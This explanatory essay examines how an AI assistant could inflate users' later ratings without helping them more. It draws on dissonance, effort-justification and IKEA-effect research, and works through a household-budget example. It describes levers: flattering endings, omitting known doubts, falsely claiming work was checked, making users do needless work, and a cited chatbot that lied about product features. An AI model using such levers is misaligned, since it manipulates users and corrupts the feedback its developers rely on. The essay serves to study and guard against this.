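# Psychological levers an AI assistant could use to inflate users' later evaluations

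## What a later evaluation measures and how it can be inflated

An AI assistant is a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks, either in conversation or as an agent that works on the user's files and accounts. Companies that build assistants ask users what they thought of the help, and use the answers to compare versions of a model and to train new ones. A retrospective evaluation is a judgment of the help that a user gives after a session or a longer period of use. It depends on how good the help was, but also on what the user remembers, how hard the user worked, what the assistant said about its own work, and the wording of the question. Psychologists have studied influences like these since the 1950s, mostly in settings that didn't involve computers.

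An assistant can raise a user's later rating without helping the user more. A lever is anything an assistant says or does that has this effect. If the ratings are used in training, training can favor assistants that use levers, even if nobody intended it.

### How companies collect ratings

The simplest signals are attached to a single response. ChatGPT users can give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can leave a heart on a message. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 percent of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Hearts are concentrated in conversations involving companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one to end a conversation warmly. A heart left for that reason is attached to one message but probably expresses a view of the whole conversation, which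 makes it a small retrospective evaluation.

Other questions cover the whole session. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes see the prompt "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic states that it records only the rating, not the transcript. Without a transcript, a company can't tell which response led to a rating, but it could still track how the average rating shifts when it changes the model.

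Surveys cover a longer period of use. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains how an administrator can put short questions to staff, inside the product, about how they use Claude. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, respondents report what share of the work they now do with Claude they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. They can't answer that from one session, so they have to sum up a period of use from memory.

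### From a rating to a reward

Reinforcement learning can use these judgments to train a model. In the process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them on several reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' interactions with its current model into reward signals and can produce a new version of the model every five hours.

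Most responses never get a rating, so a company that wants to score all of them needs a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval. Han and colleagues built one from a million examples of live traffic. They labeled a response 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react. They then oversampled the responses with hearts until these made up a tenth of the data. The reward model learned to estimate the probability of a heart from up to ten turns of conversation and the response that followed. During training, the assistant wrote four candidate responses at a time, and the updates favored the one that scored best. The heart score had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, which were both based on expert annotators' judgments.

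The original users play no further part in this. Any feature of a response that was associated with hearts in the old data raises the score, whether or not it helped anyone. By 2025, live tests had already shown that this resulted in reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the designers did not want.

Ratings can also influence which models are released, even when they aren't used in training. Before a release, OpenAI tries the model with a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score correlated closely (0.95) with the rate of heart reactions from live users across ten model versions. They recommend using this score, together with other checks, to decide whether to release a version. A company that keeps the versions users rate well selects for high ratings, much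 as training does, but more slowly.

Developers know that approval in the moment is a poor guide. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, it repeated the aim of measuring usefulness over the long term. A later judgment is better in that it can take in consequences the user could not see at the time. But it is still a user's report from memory, and the assistant has had more chances to influence it.

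### Endorsement on reflection

A later evaluation is especially useful for people who use an assistant heavily, because it lets them judge for themselves whether their reliance is good. Hours of use cannot distinguish a healthy habit from an unhealthy one, since a programmer and a lonely teenager may both spend four hours a day with the same assistant. If the company made the judgment instead, it would be telling other people how to live.

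In *Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, though the case changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, they want Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life. This standard lets them reject products that hold people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests, without replacing the user's idea of a good life with the company's.

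The wording, though, refers to what a person *would* endorse after reflecting. A survey records what they say at the time, perhaps after ten seconds' thought, and perhaps just after the assistant has remarked on how well things are going. A user's endorsement, meaning a later statement that their use was good for them, is evidence of what they would endorse after reflecting. That evidence is weaker if the assistant helped produce the statement, and users sometimes give high marks to sessions that harmed them.

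A user may also find that an assistant worked without endorsing its use. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send email. After each task, the students rated it on seven five-point scales and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it. The students rated its success at 3.70 on average and their wish that the agent would ask before acting at 4.65, the highest average on any scale other than success across all five tasks. All 20 objected that it had sent the message without a confirmation step, including one who had told it to send. In another task, the agent planned a two-day schedule. Success averaged 4.30, but eight students were surprised that it had also written a file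 into their folder. The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for this pattern, in which the user accepts the result but regrets that the agent acted without authorization.

The name slightly overstates the finding. The students minded an action that the agent took without a preview, but they did not regret handing over the task itself, and none of them ended the study unwilling to use the tool at all. The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so part of the unease may have been about its quality. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected their answers. Even so, the same students answered "did it work?" and "am I glad it did that for me?" differently, minutes apart, so a company that asks only the first question learns little about how users would answer the second.

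### Reported and informed ratings

In a hypothetical session, a user spends 90 minutes making a household budget with an assistant. The user uploads bank statements, answers questions about regular bills, sets limits for food and travel, and ends up with a spreadsheet that looks complete. The user doesn't notice that the assistant has entered a yearly insurance bill of $1,200 as $10 a month instead of $100, so the budget shows $90 a month that the household doesn't have. The user's informed rating is the one they would give if they knew about the error and how the following months would turn out, and nobody tried to sway them. In this case it is 5 out of 10. At the end of the session, the user gives it an 8.

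The reported rating breaks down as

R = V + L + e

where R is the reported rating, V the informed rating, L the lever effect (the points that the assistant's levers add) and e noise, such as a bad mood, a slip of the finger or a habit of giving everything an 8. Here R is 8 and V is 5, so L and e together come to 3. Nothing in the equation fixes how the three points divide. Some of them might be there even if the assistant had used no lever at all, simply because the user has not seen the mistake. Honest ignorance of that kind belongs in e, and for that reason e need not average out to zero over many users. If the assistant's own record showed a doubt about the insurance figure and it kept quiet, the silence is a lever and belongs in L.

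Nobody observes V, not even the user who supplies R. The company sees only R, and a reward built on R increases by the same amount for a point of V as for a point of L. If correcting the insurance figure and adding a flattering last paragraph each move the rating from 7 to 8, both earn the same reward in training.

An experimenter can still measure L without knowing V by holding the work fixed and changing one thing the assistant says. For example, the experimenter could give half of a large group the faulty budget with a neutral closing message, and the other half the same budget with a flattering one. If users are assigned at random, V and the users' ignorance are equal on average in both halves, so the difference in mean R is the effect of the flattery. Many classic experiments on how people judge their own past experiences use this design, with a boring task or a dull discussion in place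 of the budget.

Another way is to inform people and then ask them again. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 online participants. Participants shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn its features only by asking a chatbot. The researchers had trained one chatbot on judgments made at the end of the conversation and another on judgments made after a simulated outcome. In both cases, a language model played the customer during training. The human participants rated the service, buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and everyone rated again.

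| | First rating (of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Chatbot trained on judgments after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good from their first ratings alone. If the second rating stands in for V, the first chatbot had a surplus of 1.09 points. Much of that was probably lever effect, since a chatbot with the same kind of training told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A false claim like this raises the first rating, and it lowers V because people then buy the wrong thing. The second rating only approximates V, because buyers learned a single fact, non-buyers learned nothing new, and everyone had already given a first rating.

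### Would the user take the points back?

V is hard to apply to one sentence in one session. A more practical test of inflation is whether the user would take back the extra points after learning how they arose. Suppose the assistant ends the budget session by writing that the user now has a reliable plan and did the hard part superbly, and this raises the user's rating from 7 to 8. The extra point is inflation if the user would withdraw it after learning that nobody checked the plan and that training had favored such endings because they raise ratings. Most people would presumably go back to 7 or lower.

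Askell and colleagues offer Claude a similar heuristic, which treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable sharing, or that it expects the person to be upset to learn about. This heuristic depends on what the assistant expects beforehand. The take-back test applies even where training has produced a lever and nothing in the assistant resembles an intention, because it depends on the rating afterwards.

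Some summaries make a rating more accurate in one respect and inflate it in another. After 90 minutes, the user may have forgotten that the assistant caught a duplicate rent payment. An accurate summary reminds them, and they raise their rating by a point. They have no reason to withdraw that point, since catching the payment was a real service and the summary moved R closer to V. But suppose every line of the summary is true, and it omits that the insurance figure was a guess. A user who learned of the omission would keep the point for the rent but withdraw any confidence the omission had added. Askell and colleagues include technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways to create a false impression, so a summary can inflate a rating even if it contains no factual errors.

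Effort is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant has the user go through three months of payments by hand, and the user values the budget more because of the work. If the work taught the user where the money goes, the session really was better and the higher evaluation is justified. If the assistant could have sorted the payments in seconds and the user learned nothing, the user would feel cheated. In practice, an hour of sorting probably teaches the user something and also inflates the evaluation, and the user may be unable to say how much of the increase comes from each.

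The test is also hard to apply to a real person. Someone who has already given an 8 may defend it, and a successful lever would produce the same refusal to take points back. Someone who resents being influenced may take back more points than the lever added. The test therefore depends on the same hypothetical user as V, one who is well informed and unswayed, and it is better suited to sorting kinds of behavior in advance than to correcting one person's score.

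### Where a lever can act

In the budget session there are four points at which an assistant could raise R and leave the insurance error where it is.

1. What the user did. The assistant can have the user do laborious work, or get the user to declare the plan a good one, and people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have done and said.
2. What the user remembers. The assistant can finish on praise or on some pleasant step, such as naming the savings account, which may then count for more than the tedious hour before it.
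3. What the user is told. The assistant can report that it checked every figure when it did not, or assure a user who comes back every evening that this much reliance is healthy.
4. How the question is put. "Do you feel more in control of your money now?" invites a better answer than "Have you checked the totals?"

The company usually writes the rating form, but an assistant can ask its own question just before the form appears, and the form itself may be biased toward certain answers. When OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break from long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, its example showed two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI does not describe the clicks as ratings, but neither button suited a user who wanted to stop and had not been helped.

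## Cognitive dissonance: justifying a choice or a statement, 1956–2024

In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why people's opinions come to match their own actions and statements. It became one of the most influential theories in psychology. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort a person feels when two of their beliefs conflict, or when they have acted against a belief. The person tries to end the discomfort, and one way is to change their mind.

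### Festinger's theory

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, consider someone who privately believes X but has publicly said "not X". The belief and the statement don't fit together, since a person who believes X would normally say X. But if somebody paid or threatened the person to say it, the payment or threat does fit with the statement, because it explains why they said it.

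The total dissonance therefore depends on both kinds of facts. If D stands for everything that conflicts with the statement and C for everything that supports it, Festinger and Carlsmith treat the dissonance as a function of

D / (D + C)

For example, if D is 4, a small payment worth 1 gives a dissonance of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and a large one worth 12 gives 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. Dissonance is greatest when the pressure was only just enough to get the person to speak. This leads to the odd prediction that the less you pay people to say something they don't believe, the more they will come to believe it.

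People tend to reduce dissonance by changing whichever belief is easiest to change. They can't take back a statement that someone else has heard, and it is hard for them to persuade themselves that one dollar is a lot of money. It is much easier to change their opinion about whether an hour was boring. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of a man who eats meat although this conflicts with his values. He may convince himself that "ethical meat" doesn't really harm animals, and then feel better without changing his diet.

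### Two early experiments

In the first well-known experiment, published in 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The second time, people rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. Psychologists call this change "spreading" and the method the "free-choice paradigm". According to Festinger, the good points of the rejected product conflict with having rejected it, so people play them down.

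Festinger and Carlsmith tested the prediction about payment with 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools onto a tray and taking them off again, then half an hour turning square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended that the study was over and had tested how expectations affect performance. He said his usual helper was away and he needed someone to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. He offered some students $1 for this and others $20. The next participant, who was really an undergraduate working for the researchers, said that a friend had found the experiment boring, and most of the students assured her that it was interesting.

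Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what anyone had been paid asked each student to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. The control group, who had told nobody anything, averaged −0.45. Students paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. The $1 group was also the most willing to take part in a similar experiment, though that difference could have been due to chance. The groups hardly differed on how much they said they had learned, a question unrelated to what they had told anyone.

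One rival explanation was that the students paid $1 had argued harder and so persuaded themselves. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters scored them without knowing how much each student had been paid. If anything, the students paid $20 were slightly more persuasive. Bem later proposed that people infer their opinion from what they have said, without feeling any discomfort.

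The experiment was small. The researchers discarded 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group, which left 20 in each group. The seven included two who told the woman the truth, one who refused the job, and one who asked for her phone number so he could explain later. These students were probably among the least likely to decide that turning pegs was fun, so dropping them may have raised the $1 group's average.

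### Spreading without a change of mind

In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out a flaw in Brehm's method that had gone uncorrected for half a century. A choice gives the experimenter new information about what the person already liked, so spreading can appear even if nobody's liking has changed.

Suppose a person always likes a mug at 7 out of 10 and a lamp at 5. Each rating they give is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, so the mug gets a 6 or an 8, and the lamp a 4 or a 6. The experimenter wants the choice to be difficult, so she uses only pairs with equal first ratings, which here means both got a 6.

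The person now chooses. Since they do like the mug more, suppose they take it 80 percent of the time. When they rate both objects again, the mug averages 7 and the lamp 5. If they took the mug, the chosen object has gone up by one point and the rejected one down by one, a spread of 2. If they took the lamp, the spread is −2. The average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

The experimenter sees a spread of 1.2 points and concludes that choosing changed the person's preferences, but the liking was 7 and 5 throughout.

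One remedy is to have a second group rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. Their choice can't have affected either rating, yet in this example they also show a spread of 1.2. If people who choose between the two ratings show a spread of 1.5, only the extra 0.3 is due to choosing. Another remedy is a blind choice, in which people don't know which object they are picking. Their choice then doesn't depend on which object they like more, so the artifact averages out to zero.

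Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, replied that Chen and Risen's general proof is mathematically incorrect, although a more limited version holds. They also noted that researchers had found spreading in blind choices, where the flaw should be absent. The example of the mug and the lamp doesn't depend on the general proof, and one such case is enough to make the uncorrected experiments hard to interpret. But the corrected experiments have mostly supported Brehm. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), a response to the critique, supported both claims, as its title indicates. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled studies free of the artifact and concluded that the change is real.

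A company can make the same mistake with its own data. If users pick one of two budget layouts and later rate their pick higher, picking it may have made them like it more, or they may have picked it because they already liked it more.

### The 39-laboratory replication

Festinger and Carlsmith's method, known as induced compliance, was not tested on a large scale until 2024. By then researchers had mostly switched from varying the payment to varying freedom of choice. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply telling the others to write. Students who are told to write have an excuse, so according to the theory they should feel less dissonance and change their opinion less. In a typical study from 1983, Croyle and Cooper had students argue for a ban on alcohol on campus. With ten students in each group, they found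 an effect of d = 2.40. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and in social psychology it is typically about 0.3 or 0.4.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this study with improvements in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Reviewers approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data. The laboratories recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis included 3,822 of them. Most laboratories told the students that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees and that a committee was collecting arguments. Two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for the increase. The experimenter reminded one of these groups that it was "completely up to you", and the students in that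 group also signed a form. A third group, equally free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

| | Argued for the increase, free to refuse | Argued for the increase, told to write | Wrote on a neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the increase afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since a survey at least a week earlier | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
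| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer but made no difference to their opinion of the fees (d = −0.03, 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Students who had freely argued for the increase supported it more than those who wrote on a neutral topic (d = 0.26), though at 2.60 out of 9 they were still firmly against it. Vaidis and colleagues kept students who had refused to write or had ignored the instructions, because excluding the most stubborn people would favor the theory. The results were much the same when they excluded these students.

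So something about the essay moved opinions, but it is unclear whether this was dissonance. In the Association for Psychological Science's report *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers said that the essay's effect tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted. But the most uncomfortable students supported the increase less than the others, and adding discomfort to the statistical model made the essay's effect larger. Both results should have been the opposite if discomfort had caused the change. This doesn't refute the theory, since the students reported their discomfort after giving their opinion, and a change of opinion may already have relieved it.

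A simpler possibility is self-persuasion. Students who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them good. In two studies by Janis and King, which Festinger and Carlsmith knew of, people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their opinion more than people who only heard a speech or read out a prepared one. In the 2024 study, the students who wrote on a neutral topic had no reason to think of arguments for the increase, so comparing them with the others can't separate the effect of contradicting oneself from the effect of thinking up arguments.

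### The dispute over the replication

In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answered commentaries from several psychologists. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones had raised the most important objection. The students who were told to write still rated their freedom at 4.44, close to the middle of the scale, so perhaps they also felt dissonance and the reminder could not add to it. Sleegers and colleagues agreed that this rating was higher than in most earlier experiments. But they pointed out that in nine earlier studies the students without a choice had felt even freer, and those researchers had still counted their results as support for the theory.

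Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suspected that the short filler task before the essay might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes or folding clothes. If a filler task is enough to remove the effect, the effect should hardly ever occur outside a laboratory. It would then also be rare among an assistant's users, who usually turn to the assistant in the middle of other work.

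Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalyzed the data, grouping the students by how free they said they had felt, regardless of whether they had received the reminder. Among students who had argued for the increase, only those who reported high freedom shifted their views toward what they had written. Pauer and colleagues take this to suggest that felt choice matters after all.

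The correlation between how free students felt and how much they supported the increase is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned the students to feel free. As Sleegers and colleagues note, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pushed into writing and refuse to change position. People who generally feel in control of their lives may also find it easier to change their minds. And among students who wrote on a neutral topic, those who felt freer supported the increase less, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

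The older studies are weak evidence against the replication. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay method and varied choice, and found an average of about 17 people per group. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.43, and none of the 104 had that many. None had registered its analysis in advance. Studies this small usually miss a modest effect, and tend to overestimate it when they detect it. If journals mostly published the successes, decades of agreement would show little. In another commentary, Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann noted that the choice of laboratory or researchers' lack of expertise seldom explains failed replications in general. The results of this replication also did not differ significantly between laboratories.

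Sleegers and colleagues tested only one of the methods behind dissonance theory, and they don't claim to have disproved it. But little support remains for the belief that reminding people of their freedom reliably makes them change their minds.

### "You chose this" and "tell me why it works"

Suppose the user with the household budget privately thinks the food limit is too tight. One version of the assistant ends the session by saying, "You chose this approach, and you could have picked any other." Another asks the user to write their partner a few lines on why the plan will work. Both versions produce the same budget, with the same mistake about the insurance.

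The replication gives little reason to expect any effect from the reminder, although traditional dissonance theory predicts a substantial one, especially if the user has just defended the plan. If users' ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top of the confidence interval for the effect of choice (d = 0.04) is less than a tenth of a point, and the effect of writing (d = 0.26) is about half a point. Half a point is modest next to the 3-point gap between the user's reported 8 and informed 5, but a company comparing averages across thousands of users could easily detect it.

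These figures are only a rough guide. Most students had an opinion on tuition fees before the experiment began, while a user's opinion of a new budget is an hour old and may change more easily. But the students gave their opinion directly after writing, and a half-point change at the end of a session might disappear before a survey the following week. If dissonance is responsible, the request should work only on users who have doubts, because users without doubts don't contradict themselves by praising the budget. If self-persuasion is responsible, users who already like the budget may come to like it more, and a user who sends a message the assistant drafted would probably change less than one who thinks of the reasons.

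Asking the user to write the explanation isn't necessarily manipulative. The partner may need it, and if writing it reminds the user of real advantages, the extra points are deserved. But if the message says that the household can save an extra $90 a month, that claim depends on the insurance mistake, and the user would take the points back if they knew.

Letting users make a real choice is different from reminding them that they had one. Vaidis and colleagues varied how free students felt to write an essay, rather than asking them to choose between two things. The corrected versions of Brehm's experiment suggest that choosing can make people like what they pick more. An assistant that let the user pick between two nearly identical budgets might therefore get a slightly better evaluation, even if saying "you chose this" afterwards adds nothing.

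### Regret over what users shared

Users also make a choice when they tell an assistant something private. Dissonance theory suggests that users who later doubt whether this was wise may resolve the conflict by deciding that it was. They would then report less regret than they otherwise would, and a survey would overstate how much they endorse their own use of the assistant.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured whether people regretted sharing personal information with a chatbot. Participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and the researchers analyzed data from the 992 who finished and passed an attention check. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and a third had neither. After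 the last session, participants rated how far they agreed that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again.

Participants' regret was slightly higher with the questionnaire version (d = 0.13) and the memory version (d = 0.08) than with the chatbot that had no information about them, but neither difference was statistically significant. One of the paper's captions suggests that the questionnaire version may increase regret, but the test doesn't support that. The rate at which participants revealed personal details rose faster from day to day with the memory version, but they didn't regret it noticeably more.

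The experiment didn't test dissonance. Dissonance could have produced its result if people who revealed more also did more to justify it, but there are simpler explanations. The participants may have found the advice useful, and nothing bad had come of what they told the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary how free people felt to share, and they had no group that discussed the same topics without sharing anything. They also paid everyone $20 an hour to hold conversations on set topics, such as a time when someone had hurt them. In Festinger's terms, the pay and the instructions both add to C, so participants had less to justify than someone who confides in an assistant at home for no reward. About a tenth of those who completed the first session left before the fifth, and anyone who left because they regretted what they had said never answered the question.

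## Effort justification: valuing what took work, 1959 onwards

In Festinger's theory, payment reduces people's need to justify an unpleasant task by giving them a reason to do it, whereas hard work increases that need. Someone who has struggled for a mediocre result believes both that they worked hard for it and that it isn't very good. They can't undo the work, but they can decide that the result is better than they first thought. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) define effort justification as people justifying their past efforts by coming to like what they obtained through them. If this happens with AI assistants, an assistant that made its users work harder than necessary could get better ratings for the same result.

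### The embarrassment test

People who went through a lot to join a club often think highly of it, but this doesn't show that the effort raised their opinion, because the people who most want to join will also put up with the most. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills avoided this problem by randomly assigning 63 college women who had signed up for discussions on the psychology of sex to three groups of 21. The experimenter told women in two of the groups that before joining the discussions they had to pass an "embarrassment test", in which they read aloud to him while he judged how shy they were. In the severe version they read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages from novels. In the mild version they read five words, such as "virgin" and "petting". The third group took no test.

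Each woman then listened through headphones to what she believed was a live discussion by the group she had just joined. In fact it was a recording of three students talking haltingly about sexual behavior in animals, and Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could. Afterwards she rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15. The ratings added up to 166.7 on average for women who had taken no test, 171.1 after the mild test and 195.3 after the severe one. Per scale, that is about 10 points after the mild test and 11.5 after the severe one. The difference between these two groups works out at d = 0.73, which is large for social psychology, although groups of 21 can't measure it precisely. (The paper also contains a small discrepancy. The untested group's scores for the discussion and for the participants add up to 170.1, not 166.7. The severe group is well ahead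 either way.)

The mild test made almost no difference. Aronson and Mills thought it was too painless to need justifying, and that a woman who did feel some discomfort could easily tell herself it had been nothing. If they were right, a few tiresome questions from an assistant shouldn't improve a user's opinion of it. The user would have to go through something they couldn't dismiss afterwards.

### Electric shocks and rival explanations

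The result had other possible explanations. The explicit passages might have aroused the women or made them curious about the group. After the test, a harmless discussion might have been a relief, or seemed pleasant by contrast. The women might also have been in a good mood because they had passed.

Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out these possibilities in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). According to the British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015), they replaced the sexual material with electric shocks. They recruited half of the participants for a discussion club and told them the shocks were part of its screening test. The other half thought they were only taking part in a psychology experiment. In each half, some received weak shocks and others received shocks that most of them called extremely unpleasant. The researchers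 told some participants that they had passed the test and others that they had failed, then played everyone a worthless discussion about cheating in college.

Stronger shocks led to higher ratings, but only among participants who had taken them to join the club. Relief or contrast should have affected everyone who had been in pain, so neither can explain the result. The pleasure of passing can't explain it either, because participants who heard they had passed gave lower ratings than those who heard they had failed.

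Researchers have since returned to contrast to explain other effects of effort. Thomas Zentall and his colleagues found that pigeons also prefer a reward that follows harder work, though they presumably don't need to justify their effort. They argue that any reward seems better after something unpleasant, in children as well as in animals. Contrast could therefore raise a user's rating of an assistant without any dissonance.

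There seems to be no large direct replication of either experiment. The 39-laboratory study of 2024 tested only the essay method. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated Aronson and Mills's experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. The British Psychological Society's article calls this a failed replication and objects that the initiation, a set of subtraction problems, hardly resembled a real one. In her own summary, however, Kamau reports that the effect of severity depended on whether people had received the reward. Ethics committees would probably not approve Gerard and Mathewson's shocks today, so the best evidence for the effect of a severe initiation is still two experiments from the 1950s and 1960s.

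### Initiations outside the laboratory

If suffering for a group makes people like it, the effect should appear in student societies, since some put newcomers through far worse than an embarrassing reading. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared two Dutch student organizations. One sent about 200 women to a campsite for a week, where they dug ditches, slept and ate too little, and stood through roll calls that could last four hours. Senior members might then humiliate them at evening gatherings held later. The other took 47 men and women camping under much easier conditions and let them keep their own clothes and watches.

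One to two weeks after the initiations ended, the newcomers rated how much they liked the group on a scale from 1 to 5. Lodewijkx and Syroit drew two random samples of 46 newcomers from the harsh organization, and these samples averaged 3.96 and 4.16. The 46 newcomers who answered in the mild organization averaged 4.12. Liking had risen by similar amounts in both organizations since the campsite. Within the combined sample, the more depressed people felt, the less they liked the group (a correlation of −0.39 at the end). Under dissonance theory, the most miserable newcomers should have had the most to justify, and so should have liked the group more.

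The two organizations differed in many other ways, including size, politics and whether they admitted men, as Lodewijkx and Syroit acknowledge. But ten women left the harsh campsite during the first week. They were probably among those who liked it least, so their departure should have biased the comparison in the theory's favor. Even so, the remaining members of the harsh organization liked it no more than members of the mild one liked theirs.

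In a longer American study, *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* (2022), the anthropologist Aldo Cimino and the psychologist Benjamin Thomas tracked six intakes of new members at an anonymous fraternity. The recruits filled in surveys at five points during an induction of about ten weeks (Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*). They rated how harsh and how much fun it was, and answered seven measures of solidarity so that the result would not depend on the choice of one. The recruits did grow closer to each other and to the fraternity, but this had much more to do with fun than with harshness. Cimino told the student newspaper that severity had slight positive relationships with solidarity, but that the effect of fun "dwarfed" them (The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities*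 (2022)).

The study covered a single fraternity and didn't assign any recruits to a gentler induction, so Cimino and Thomas can't exclude a modest effect of hazing. They don't think anyone else has established one. In *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?* (2026), they write that there is minimal rigorous, direct evidence for any of the main theories of hazing.

The field studies and the experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. Effort may influence a judgment mainly when people have little else to base it on. Aronson and Mills's participants had only a single recording to judge by, while a fraternity recruit has ten weeks of parties, friendships and insults. A user looking at a new budget is more like Aronson and Mills's participants, because the budget's quality will become clear only over the following months.

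### Therapy that worked because it was hard

Effort can also change outcomes. The psychologists Danny Axsom and Joel Cooper suspected that some of the benefit of psychotherapy comes from the work patients put into it. In a study published in 1985, they offered people who wanted to lose weight a treatment that was really a series of mental tasks unrelated to dieting. Some participants got demanding tasks, others got easy ones, and a control group got no treatment. After three weeks, those with the demanding tasks had lost slightly more weight than the others. The gap had grown after six months and remained after a year.

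Cooper had earlier reported something similar for people who were afraid of snakes. Strenuous exercise, presented as therapy, helped them approach a snake about as well as an established treatment did, provided they felt they had chosen it freely. The 2024 replication found that reminders of free choice didn't change opinions, so the role of free choice now seems less certain. Both studies were small, and they aren't enough evidence to recommend arithmetic as a treatment for obesity.

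If the weight-loss result is real, the treatment benefited patients rather than just inflating their opinion of it, because a scale measures weight regardless of how patients feel about their effort. Patients who learned that the tasks were arbitrary might be annoyed about the deception, but they would still have lost the weight. Most would have no reason to take back a good rating of the outcome, though they would have been wrong about why the treatment worked.

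For an assistant, it therefore matters whether the result depends on what the user does next. A user who has worked hard on a food limit may be more determined to keep to it, which would save the household money. But determination won't reduce a $1,200 insurance bill to $120. The same hour of work could therefore raise the informed rating by helping the user keep to the food limit, and also make the user more confident in a budget that is still wrong.

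### Work people do themselves

In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named the "IKEA effect", people's extra liking for things they have made. Participants who assembled plain IKEA storage boxes would pay more for them than other people would pay for identical ready-made ones. In another experiment, people who folded origami animals valued their own clumsy attempts almost as highly as others valued animals folded by experts, and expected other people to share their opinion.

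The effect disappeared when people undid their work or could not finish it. People who built a Lego set and then took it apart did not value it more than people who received it already built. Participants who had to stop halfway through assembling a box offered less for it than those who finished.

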